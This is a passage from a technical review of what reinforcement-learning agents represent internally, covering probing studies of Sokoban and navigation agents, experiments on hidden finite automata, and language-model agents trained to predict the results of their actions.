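The network's design also made this rule unusually easy to learn. Each position in a hidden layer corresponds to a square of the board, the kernels are three squares wide, and the same weights apply everywhere. Sokoban's rules are also local and the same everywhere. The network still had to learn from reward which way each channel should shift, but we should not expect training on reward to produce such a tidy model in a network with no built-in layout, like that of the blind agents. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a non-recurrent network and in a simplified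 Pac-Man game, and leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the network searches, meaning that it compares several plans and picks the best. Bush and colleagues thought the decoded plans looked like a search from both ends. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search, because they could not find a value for each plan. Their later work mostly supports the view that it does. Two equally good paths can be active at once until the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. But this comparison is crude, since the activations don't get weaker along longer paths and a shorter path is usually chosen just because it connects the box to the target sooner.

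### What reward selects

The blind agents and the Sokoban agents learned a great deal from reward, but the reward-only agent that explored a room could not answer questions about the shapes and colours of the objects in it. The obvious explanation is that agents trained on reward learn what helps them earn it. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested this more directly, with agents whose only loss was the error in their action values.

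They measured how much an agent's hidden state contains about the correct belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has seen and done. The belief can be updated step by step:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o' \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s).$$

Here $O(o' \mid s')$ is the probability of the new observation in state $s'$. Suppose an agent is certain that it is in cell 3 of a corridor, and a step right works 80% of the time. After the step, the belief is 0.2 for cell 3 and 0.8 for cell 4. The agent then sees a light that is visible 10% of the time from cell 3 and 90% of the time from cell 4. Multiplying each belief by the probability of seeing the light gives 0.02 and 0.72, which normalize to about 0.03 and 0.97. An exact update uses the transition probabilities, so a recurrent network that tracks the belief well must have learned something that serves the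 same purpose, at least for the situations it meets. As in Sokoban, this would be stored in the weights.

One test environment was a T-shaped maze in which the first observation shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and the agent has to remember this while it walks along a corridor. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 possible states, 51 positions for each of the two layouts. A hidden state that always identified the right one would contain $\log_2 102 = 6.67$ bits about the belief. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Across five types of recurrent network and all stages of training, the correlation between information about the belief and return was 0.82. In a maze with random slips and two versions of a mountain walk, the correlations were between 0.55 and 0.60.

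A change in behaviour could produce the same pattern, because an agent that never leaves the start visits few states and its hidden state has little to contain. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement with actions chosen by other policies, including a completely random one. The information in the hidden state still rose during training, although it was lower when the actions were more random. A random policy produces the same kind of histories throughout training, so the increase under that policy must come from changes in the network.

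They then added up to four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, information about the variables that mattered went up, while information about the drifting ones went down but didn't reach zero. With four drifting variables in the maze, the hidden state still contained more information about them than about the agent's situation, because there was much more to know about them. A probe could therefore find irrelevant facts in a well-trained agent. Training on reward reduced the irrelevant information only gradually, and both trends continued long after the agent had learned to act perfectly.

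The blind agents' memories had the same bias, since a decoder located places the agent had visited on a detour less accurately than places on the useful part of its route. Which information is useful also depends on the whole training set. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned near-perfect shortest paths there but failed every trip in a new house. The reward was the same, but the agent could now earn it without learning how to explore an unknown building.

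### Value learning as a predictive loss

One could object that all of these agents learned to make predictions. A value function is itself a prediction, since it is a general value function whose cumulant is the task reward. Every agent in this section learned one, and Lambrechts and colleagues' agents learned nothing else. On this view, training on "reward alone" means that the network predicts only reward.

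The objection is correct, and it matters for more than terminology, because predicting reward can require facts that acting doesn't. In the T-shaped maze, an agent that can recognise the end of the corridor needs to remember only one bit, up or down, because it can walk right until the corridor ends and then turn. To predict values, it also has to know how far it has come. The treasure gives a reward of 4, which with a discount factor of 0.98 is worth 3.27 from ten steps away and 1.46 from fifty. Position accounts for 5.67 of the 6.67 bits. No agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return. One would expect this if the network has to get the values right first, but it makes little sense if the network needs the information only to choose actions. Lambrechts and colleagues note that action values generally require more information about the past than the best policy does.

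The value head may also use the Sokoban plans. In the version of the game that Taufeeque and colleagues used, the agent loses 0.1 points per step, so 20 remaining moves mean 2 points of penalties. They suggest that the value head estimates this total by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the value loss has been training the network to represent complete paths, even though the policy needs only the next move. For the blind agents, the value head's target was close to the walking distance to the goal.

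A policy-gradient agent without a value head would be the natural comparison. The simplest such method, REINFORCE, changes the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the agent's history and $G_t$ is the return that followed. If the agent turns up and finds the treasure, the update makes turning up more likely in that situation. The network never outputs an estimate of the return, so there is no prediction error. In the T-shaped maze, this method would give the network a reason to remember the one bit and no direct reason to keep track of its position.

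Actor-critic agents such as the blind navigators and the Sokoban players use both policy and value losses to train the same layers. With a stop-gradient before the value head, only the policy's gradient would reach the memory, though the value estimates could still make the policy's updates less noisy. Lambrechts and colleagues left policy-gradient and actor-critic agents to future work, but expected similar results because a policy's value function approaches the optimal one as the policy improves. This is a good reason to expect similar results from a value network, but a weaker one for a network that learns only to act, because it could do so without most of the information a value network needs.

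Value is a narrow prediction, and because of value equivalence it can leave much of the dynamics undetermined. The Sokoban network learned more about pushing boxes than its value estimates strictly required. It seems to have learned the rule because applying it repeatedly finds good moves on new boards with little computation.

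## A controlled test with hidden automata

In probing studies, agents that differed in what they knew usually also differed in several other ways, such as their inputs, their training data or how much their reward depended on the probed facts. Allchin designed tasks small enough for an experimenter to vary the reward learning, the observations and the prediction loss separately. In these tasks, an agent must know a hidden state to earn the best possible reward, and the experimenter can calculate both the state and that reward exactly.

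### Steering a count towards even

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. The simplest, parity, has two states, one for an even number of 1s so far and one for an odd number. Training episodes last 4 to 32 steps. At each step, the automaton reads a 0 or a 1 and updates its state. The agent picks the symbol on about half of the steps, and a coin flip determines it on the rest. In the parity task, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the count of 1s is even at the end and 0 if it is odd.

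The agent sees every symbol, whether it controls the current step, and how many steps remain. It never sees the state but could always work it out by counting.

To find the best possible reward, Allchin works backwards from the end. Let $V(q,r)$ be the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $c$ the chance that the agent controls a step, and $\delta(q,a)$ the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. Then

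$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a),r-1),$$

where $V(q,0)$ is 1 for a winning state and 0 otherwise. With one step left in parity, an agent that controls the step is certain to win, because it can add a 1 to an odd count or a 0 to an even one. If it doesn't control the step, it wins half the time. Both states are therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Since they are worth the same, nothing the agent does earlier can improve its chances, and 0.75 is the best possible result at any length. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum. All the rewards below are fractions of the optimum.

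A linear probe then predicts the state from the agent's activations. The "probe gap" is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. In Allchin's ceiling test, which trains networks directly on the true states, a recurrent network learned to identify the state perfectly, even in episodes four times as long as those in training. A network that saw only a window of recent symbols failed on long episodes, as did a plain transformer on parity. All the agents discussed here use the recurrent network, so a failed probe reflects what they learned rather than what their network can represent.

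### Two ways of learning from the same reward

On parity, agents trained on reward with A2C did no better than random play, with a reward of 0.66 and a probe gap of 0.01. Before testing further, Allchin wrote down two possible explanations, that A2C was too weak or that a single reward at the end of an episode can't teach the state. The test then combined A2C and PPO with two ways of crediting actions, one that gives every step the full final reward and one that gives earlier steps less, with five runs per combination.

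On parity, PPO raised the reward to about 0.80 and the probe gap to 0.13 with full credit and 0.20 with discounted credit. On a three-state counter with full credit, switching from A2C to PPO raised the reward from 0.51 to 0.96 and the gap from 0.02 to 0.34. Changing the credit scheme generally had a smaller effect. Agents can therefore learn to track hidden state from a single reward at the end, but these agents still encoded much less of it than the networks trained on the true states, whose gaps were about 0.46 on parity and 0.60 on the counter.

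*A2C is a special case of PPO* (Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2022) shows that A2C and PPO produce identical networks when their settings match. Allchin's PPO trained on each batch four times and also estimated and rescaled the credit for each action differently, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped.

With five times as much training, A2C learned the three-state counter, reaching a reward of 0.95 and a probe gap of 0.34. On parity it still performed at the level of random play, with a gap of 0.02, averaged over ten runs.

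Allchin also tried adding a reward at each step for any improvement in the agent's prospects, as measured by the exact values. The gaps rose to 0.30 on parity and 0.35 on the three-state counter, about as high as when the agents had an extra loss for predicting the true state. But this reward is calculated using the hidden state, so it gives the agent information it can't observe, like the walking-distance reward the blind navigation agents received.

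### Larger counters

The counters read the symbols as a binary number and keep its remainder after division by $k$. Each new symbol doubles the number and adds 0 or 1. With $k=5$, a remainder of 3 followed by a 1 gives 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which leaves a remainder of 2. The agent wins if the final number is divisible by $k$.

The table shows PPO results averaged over five runs. The reference is the same agent with an extra loss for predicting the true state. A real agent could use this loss only if it were given that state.

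| Number of states | Reward | Probe gap | Share of the reference's probe gap | Reward gained by adding the true-state loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.43 |

The decline is uneven, and results with five to nine states varied a lot between runs. Still, with three states the agent learned nearly as much from reward as from the true-state loss, and with eleven it learned less than a third as much. The two-state counter is easy for a different reason: whether a binary number is even depends only on its last digit.

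### Noise, clues and a prediction loss

Allchin tested whether predicting observations could make up the difference. Predicting the current symbol, an obvious choice of loss, did not help on parity or the three-state counter and sometimes lowered the reward. Half of those symbols are determined by coin flips, and the agent chooses the other half.

The more informative experiment used the five-state counter and gave the agent an extra symbol at every step. With probability $\beta$, this symbol identified the state the automaton had just reached. Otherwise it was random, and the agent couldn't tell the difference. The prediction loss trained the network to predict each extra symbol before seeing it.

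| Extra symbols | Prediction loss | Runs | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| All random | Yes | 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| One in ten shows the state | No | 5 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| One in ten shows the state | Yes | 5 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Predicting pure noise had no effect. In Lyle and colleagues' Atari experiments, by contrast, reproducing the outputs of an untrained network improved scores, apparently by preserving the agent's ability to learn. An extra head evidently had no such benefit on this counter, so the gain in the last row probably comes from the information in the symbols.

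Most of the improvement came from the observations, which raised the probe gap by 0.21 over the first row. The prediction loss raised it by another 0.09. The first row is a noisy average of three runs, but the observations still contributed more (0.14) when measured from the five-run figure of 0.24 in the previous table. Anyone comparing only the first and last rows would have attributed the whole gain to the prediction loss.

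The agent without the prediction loss could not just copy the state from its input. If there are five possible extra symbols, the one for the true state appears with probability 0.1 + 0.9/5 = 0.28, and each of the others with probability 0.18. To be right much more than 28% of the time, the agent has to combine the symbols from many steps or use them to learn to count. Once the input included these symbols, reward alone was enough to train it to do this.

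The clues are an equally weak target for prediction. A network that assigns equal probability to all five possible extra symbols has a loss of ln 5 = 1.61 nats, and perfect information about the state just reached would lower this only to 1.59. But the prediction loss provides this small signal at every step, while the reward comes once per episode. Agents trained with the prediction loss had a probe gap that matched that of agents trained on the true state.

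The loss had a larger effect on longer episodes. On episodes of 65 to 128 steps, at least twice as long as any in training, it raised the reward from 0.61 to 0.80, although the reward with the loss varied considerably between runs. On the usual lengths, the observations had already brought the reward to 0.90, so there was little left to gain, and comparing scores only on those lengths would have missed most of the benefit.

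The agents in the last two rows still generated their own training data. This matters less here than in a maze, because coin flips determined half of the symbols for both. Their similar rewards also make the probe gaps easier to compare. An agent that steers well spends more time in a few favourable states, which makes guessing more accurate and limits how large the gap can be. The gaps varied by only about 0.02 between runs, so the difference of 0.09 is unlikely to be chance, even with only five runs each.

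However, the extra symbols are a noisy version of the probe's target. The experiment shows that predicting observations helps when they directly identify the hidden state, on one counter at one level of difficulty. A robot's observations usually reveal its state much less directly. A camera image, for example, rarely contains a label for the hidden state, even on one step in ten.

### Automata that never forget

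Parity is hard despite having only two states, so the number of states does not explain which tasks are hard. Allchin suspected that a property called permutation structure does. In a permutation automaton, no symbol takes two states to the same next state. In the five-state counter, a 0 takes the states 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3, so every state has a different successor. In the two-state counter, a 0 takes both states to state 0, so whatever came before no longer matters.

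When an automaton merges states, an agent can often follow it by remembering the last few symbols. In a permutation automaton, the earliest symbol affects the current state as much as the latest one, so the agent has to keep a running count.

Permutation structure also weakens the learning signal. Suppose an agent that has not yet learned to count picks a 1 early in a parity episode. If even one later symbol is a coin flip, the final count is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent picked. The reward therefore contains no information about that choice. Allchin proves a general version for agents that don't yet react to later symbols. In an automaton with $n$ states, if $k$ later symbols are random, an action can change the chance of reward by at most

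$$2\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^k,$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much of the difference between states survives one random symbol. It is 0 for parity and 0.81 for the five-state counter, so ten random symbols shrink the counter's bound to 12% of its initial size. In a task where the agent can reach a winning state and stay there, an early action can keep its full effect to the end.

Parity is also difficult because a partial count doesn't help determine it. If an agent tracks only the last five symbols and an earlier one was a coin flip, the true parity is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the agent's count. The agent therefore gets no reward for moving closer to the right memory.

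The proof shows why learning starts slowly, not that learning is impossible. The last action in an episode always gets full credit, and its gradient can still train the memory. An agent can also avoid the bound by reacting to later symbols. In the parity task, it could remember one random symbol and repeat it on a step it controls, so that the two cancel out.

A late reward does not necessarily slow learning. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, solve a model in which an agent chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending up near a target. The number of steps hardly affects how quickly it learns to reach the target. Every velocity in that model affects the final position, however many steps follow, whereas a coin flip in parity erases the effect of everything before it. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective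 on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise attributes the difficulty of credit assignment to actions giving little information about returns, rather than to rare rewards. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists highly random environments as one cause, because actions there hardly affect what happens later.

### 153 new automata

Allchin tested the idea on 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, classifying each from its transition table before training any agent on it. An automaton counted as a failure if the probe closed less than half of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy. PPO agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. Permutation structure is a useful warning sign, but the credit argument mostly doesn't explain the 20 failures that occurred without it.

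The result held up under several checks. A more flexible probe left the permutation count at 86, and probing the agents on random play raised it to 93. One would expect agents trained on reward to ignore distinctions that don't affect it, so Allchin also merged all states with the same values and the same best actions. This changed none of the classifications, which means these agents were missing information they needed.

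Agents that lacked the state usually didn't earn much reward either. The agent earned more than 85% of the optimum in only 2 of the 106 failures. The agent that Das and colleagues trained on reward did its task well and ignored colours because they were irrelevant to the task. Most of Allchin's agents, by contrast, lacked the state because they never learned the task properly.

Agents can earn similar rewards while differing somewhat in how well they encode the state. Allchin added a "hold" action, which leaves the state unchanged, to the five-state counter. Reward rose from 0.50 to 0.89, almost the same as with the informative extra symbols, but the probe gap reached only 0.27, compared with 0.38 with those symbols.

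Hard-to-steer permutation automata make up only about 1% of the random automata that pass Allchin's filter for trivial tasks, so the 153 automata deliberately include far more of them than a random sample would. They do occur in real software, such as a 20-state automaton for checking barcodes, on which the probe did no better than chance. But Allchin also extracted automata from seven real process logs, covering activities such as loan applications and fines. All of these merge states, and agents learned all of them.

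### Editing the state

Allchin also edited activations to test whether agents use the state. In the parity task, shifting the activations from the even-count pattern to the odd-count pattern just before the last symbol should change the agent's choice from 0 to 1. In seven agents that had learned the state with the help of an auxiliary loss, these edits produced the predicted action 32% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent. Random shifts of the same size did so 0% to 21% of the time.

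The edits had no such effect on an agent whose task was to make the sequence end in 101. The probe gap was high, at 0.65, but shifting the state changed the action only 4% of the time, compared with 9% for random shifts. This result comes from a single run. The state in that task depends only on the last three symbols, and a recurrent network tends to retain recent inputs whether or not they are useful, which may explain the high probe gap. The seven successful cases all had an auxiliary loss, so they don't show whether agents that learn a counter from reward alone use the state in the same way.

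### The count and the rule for counting

These probes all test for the current state, such as "remainder 3", not for the rule that a 1 takes remainder 3 to remainder 2. In a network that counts correctly, that rule is presumably in the recurrent weights, as the rule for pushing boxes was in the Sokoban network. The better rewards on long episodes are indirect evidence that the prediction loss made the rule more reliable. Allchin did not try the direct test, which would have been to extract the transition table from the network.

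The scale is also very small. The networks have 128 hidden units, and most of the tasks have fewer than a dozen states. Allchin designed and ran all the experiments alone, and the code is public. A trial of the same method on language-model agents was only a feasibility check.

Because the reward and the extra symbols both depend on each automaton's single hidden state, the experiments can't show whether the two kinds of training would favour different facts. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* tests this with a simulated jet engine that has two hidden properties, wear and a layer of dirt. The wear builds up slowly, and the dirt hides it until the agent cleans it off. PPO agents trained on reward represented the dirt, because they had to decide when to clean, and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict its own representations of the sensor readings recovered the wear better and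 ignored the dirt. This fits the proofs in which self-prediction favours slowly changing features.

A PPO agent trained on top of that encoder, which was kept frozen, earned as much reward as an agent trained entirely on reward. This is surprising if the encoder ignores the dirt, since the agent has to react to it. The encoder may retain enough information about the dirt for the policy to use, even though the probe finds little of it.

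## Language-model agents trained to predict the results of their actions

Allchin's recurrent networks started with random weights, so anything a probe found in them had to come from the inputs or the training. An agent built on a language model, by contrast, has already learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text before it earns any reward. Much of that text describes what happens when someone opens a drawer, clicks a button or runs a faulty program. If a probe finds such a fact after reward training, the agent may have learned it in pretraining. These agents have no reward-only baseline, so researchers can only ask what further training on prediction adds.

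### What the pretrained model already contains

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested ordinary language models, with no extra training, on sequences from 40 random processes with hidden states. Linear probes could decode the correct belief about the hidden state from the models' activations. The probes generally did better than controls, including one that tested whether the activations contain only next-token probabilities. In one process, the beliefs and the next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe could tell them apart.

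The models may make little use of such information. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that the open-weight models tested encoded structure learned from a prompt in their hidden states but struggled to use it in later tasks, so it was "largely inert". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that training on records of interaction can further improve a model's predictions of the results of actions.

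### Predicting the next observation as text

The basic method needs no new network parts:

1. The model reads its instructions and the history so far, $h$, and writes an action $a$, such as going to a side table.
2. The environment carries out the action and returns a text observation $o$, such as a list of the objects on the table.
3. Training adds a loss for each token of that observation, given everything before it:

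$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(o^{(i)} \mid h, a, o^{(<i)}\big).$$

If the model gave "tomato" a probability of 0.1, that token adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to the loss. Reward training or imitation of an expert separately adjusts the probabilities of the action tokens.

A language-model agent produces both actions and predictions from one output layer, whereas UNREAL had an extra head for its predictions. Once trained, the agent can write only actions. The same format suits many environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) covers seven, and its examples include predicting the error message when a Python script runs out of memory and the screen that follows a tap on an Android phone.

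### Learning from actions the expert didn't take

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict the results of actions before training it to imitate an expert. At each step of an expert's demonstration, the model proposed several other actions. The researchers ran them all and recorded the results, such as the error message after entering an invalid date on a flight-booking page. The model learned to predict these results and those of the expert's actions. The baseline model was trained only to imitate the expert, for the same number of training steps.

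They tested three models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in eight environments. Learning to predict raised the score in all 24 combinations, by between 0.9 and 18.4 points. With the 8-billion-parameter model, success rose from 47.3% to 58.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 80.5% to 85.9% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. On ALFWorld tasks unlike those in training, it rose from 63.3% to 78.1%. When the researchers then trained on reward in three environments, the agents that had learned to predict still scored higher than those that had not.

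The baseline never saw what the alternative actions led to, so the gain could come from that information rather than from predicting it. In a second method, the model used the same results to write explanations of why the expert's action was better, then learned to produce the explanation followed by the action. This scored higher than prediction in 13 of the 24 combinations and lower in 9. A third method trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives without showing it any results, and achieved about half of prediction's gain in WebShop and slightly less in ALFWorld. The results of actions therefore seem to matter, although the third method's training soon collapsed and its scores come from the best point before that. It is much less clear that predicting the results is better than using them in other ways.

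### Adding the loss during reward training

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes PaW, a method that trains an agent on a prediction loss and a reward loss at the same time, as UNREAL does. PaW uses only the observations that the agent already collects during reward training, and adds about 2% to the training time.

Text observations contain many details that nobody could predict, such as product codes. The standard loss has a gradient on a token's raw score proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token, so the gradient is largest for those details. PaW minimises $1-p$ instead of $-\log p$, which changes the gradient to $p(1-p)$. This reduces it from 0.99 to 0.01 for a product code with $p = 0.01$, but only from 0.85 to 0.13 for a more predictable word with $p = 0.15$. PaW also ignores tokens with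 $p$ above 0.2, skips the quarter of steps where the agent was surest of its action, and reduces the weight on prediction as the agent earns more reward.

The table shows success rates for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. The reward algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average.

| Prediction target added to reward training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
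|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Real next observation, PaW's loss | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Real next observation, standard loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |
| Observations shuffled among actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |

The last two rows are the controls that most studies of auxiliary losses lack. Predicting random tokens had almost no effect, as with predicting noise in Allchin's five-state counter, so the gain depends on what the observations contain. The shuffled control doesn't show whether the model has to learn what its action did or only what usually comes next, because a shuffled observation may fit neither the action nor the situation.

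The largest gain came from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, whose success rate in WebShop rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. Without the prediction loss, it almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. With the loss, it began to succeed and could then learn from reward. If a probe found facts about the shop in this agent, the agent might therefore have learned many of them from reward rather than directly from the prediction loss.

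### Rewarding accurate predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) replaces the token-by-token loss with a reward. The model writes out its reasoning about an action, then describes the predicted next state. A separate, fixed model turns the predicted and real descriptions into vectors, and the reward is 1 if the vectors are close enough and 0 otherwise. Unlike the standard loss, this reward doesn't penalise a correct prediction for its wording. GRPO then reinforces the better predictions. If two of four predictions succeed, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the successes get a credit of +1 and the failures −1.

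The study used a 7-billion-parameter model for ALFWorld and an 8-billion-parameter model for τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests by calling software tools. Scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Standard prediction loss | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Rewarded predictions | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
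| Standard prediction loss, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Rewarded predictions, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning only to predict made the models better at acting, before they had received any reward for completing a task. A control trained with the same data and budget, but rewarded only for correct formatting, reached just 15.1 and 32.2. After training on rewarded predictions, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

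The standard loss did badly here and in Lu and colleagues' experiment. It worked for Zhang, Chen and colleagues, but their models imitated an expert afterwards, which probably repaired any damage to the ability to act. The other two experiments used no expert. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* also found that, compared with rewarding predictions, the standard loss changed far more of the network's weights and caused more forgetting. After training on ALFWorld, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.3% to 67.2% with the standard loss and to 74.9% with rewarded predictions.

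Rewarding a model for accurate predictions requires a definition of accuracy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes one reward that scores a prediction by its effect on a fixed policy's decisions. The score is high if the policy would be about as likely to take the next recorded action after reading the prediction as after reading the real state. Like value equivalence, this reward does not penalize errors that don't affect the decision. According to the survey, reward-based training of such models is less mature than supervised training.

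### Predictions the agent writes down

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model to write a forecast before it acts. They started with 200 billion tokens of agents' recorded work and inserted blocks of text at random steps. Each block summarised what happened later in the record and gave an estimated chance of success. A second stage taught the model to produce such blocks in a fixed format. In the third, reward training, a forecast earned credit if its keywords turned up in later steps and if its stated confidence $q$ was accurate:

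$$R = I - (q - I)^2,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the agent's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96 after a right answer and −0.64 after a wrong one.

The baseline used the same records without the inserted blocks. All scores below were measured after reward training. The search score averages seven question-answering tests, and the maths score is average accuracy on three years of AIME, an American competition.

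| Inserted forecasts in early training | Forecast written before acting | Search | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46.1 | 28.0 |
| No | Yes | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| Yes | No | 45.2 | 27.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 49.1 | 28.4 |
| Yes | Yes, with rewards for the forecast | 50.6 | 29.5 |

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn to predict before it learns the format, since otherwise it only imitates the look of a forecast. In the third row, early training on forecasts gave no benefit in the end unless the agent also wrote forecasts while it worked. So this method may help mainly by giving the model useful text to read before it chooses, whereas an auxiliary loss helps by changing the hidden layers. The gains in maths are small.

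### Studies that probed the activations

These four training studies evaluated their agents mainly by task success, and none probed a hidden layer. Their scores therefore have the same limits as UNREAL's, even where the controls are better.

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) studied models trained without reward. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on plans for stacking blocks and delivering packages. Some versions learned only the sequence of actions, while others also learned to write the state that followed each action. They then used linear probes to predict whether a possible next action was valid. The probes were almost perfect by the middle layers in every version, and learning to write the states made no significant difference.

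The probe's scores were so close to the maximum that they left no room to detect an improvement. The probe was also a poor measure of how well the models could plan. Versions trained on random sequences of actions reached none of their goals when given 6 to 10 blocks instead of 3 to 5, yet the probe still worked well on them. Versions trained on optimal plans ranked every valid action above every invalid one in fewer than 10% of test plans, although their activations separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly.

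*Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) comes closer to a matched test, using transformers with 8 or 16 layers that solve Rubik's cubes. Explicit training on the state of the cube made that state easier to decode. When the researchers shifted the activations towards a different state, these models were also more likely to choose a move suited to the new state. This is good evidence that prediction training can change what a transformer represents and uses. But the puzzle has one compact state, and the experiment doesn't show what prediction adds to a model already trained on text about the world.

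### Hidden automata in text

Allchin ran a small trial of the automaton tasks on Qwen2.5 language models. Each step appeared as text, with arbitrary words for the symbols and no statement of the rule. The model had to answer with a single token, so it couldn't keep count in writing.

In episodes of 8 steps, a probe on the untrained 3-billion-parameter model identified the state of the five-state counter with 61% accuracy, against 20% by chance. The model had not been given the counter's rule, but a sequence of eight binary symbols has only 256 possible values, so the activations probably kept enough of the sequence for the probe to work out the state. At 24 steps, the probe was close to chance. Even fine-tuning on the true state closed only 17% to 19% of the gap to perfect accuracy at 24 steps, compared with 52% to 57% at 8 steps, and a model with 14 billion parameters did no better than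 one with 1.5 billion.

Reward training with PPO didn't improve the agent's reward on the five-state counter at 8 steps, and the probe's accuracy stayed about the same. On a seven-state counter, where the agent controlled 80% of the steps, five of six runs reached at least 95% of the best possible reward, but four of those five then fell below the reward of random play. A policy that remembered only the last four symbols could earn 96% of the best possible reward, so a high reward alone doesn't prove that the agent tracked the full state.

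The probe's score didn't track these changes in reward. It was 87% on the untrained model, 100% and 46% on two versions saved 15 updates apart near the peak of one run, and 78% even on one collapsed agent. The state was partly decodable before training and remained so throughout, so a probe's score should be compared with its score on the untrained model rather than with chance. The reward training included no loss for predicting observations, so the trial can't show what such a loss would add.

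### What a matched test would need

A matched test would start several agents from the same pretrained model and train them all on reward. Some would also predict real observations, some would predict shuffled observations, and the rest would predict none. Lu and colleagues' experiment already has these conditions. The agents would also have to learn from the same recorded experience. Otherwise, in cases like the Llama model in WebShop, the test could not separate the effect of prediction from the effect of finding more reward.

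Household tasks are a poor environment for testing what an agent learns from predicting the results of its actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* counts as a success an agent that correctly expects to find a knife on a countertop, which any language model could have learned from text. Invented rules, like those of Allchin's counters, avoid this problem. The episodes would need to be long enough for the probe to fail on the pretrained model but short enough for the agent to learn the task, and in Allchin's trial, no length met both conditions.

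As with smaller agents, the probe should test for the effects of actions, not just the current state, and editing the activations should show whether the agent uses that information. Lu and colleagues have released their code, so an easy first step would be to retrain their agents and probe them alongside the original model, though each agent would still have learned from its own experience.
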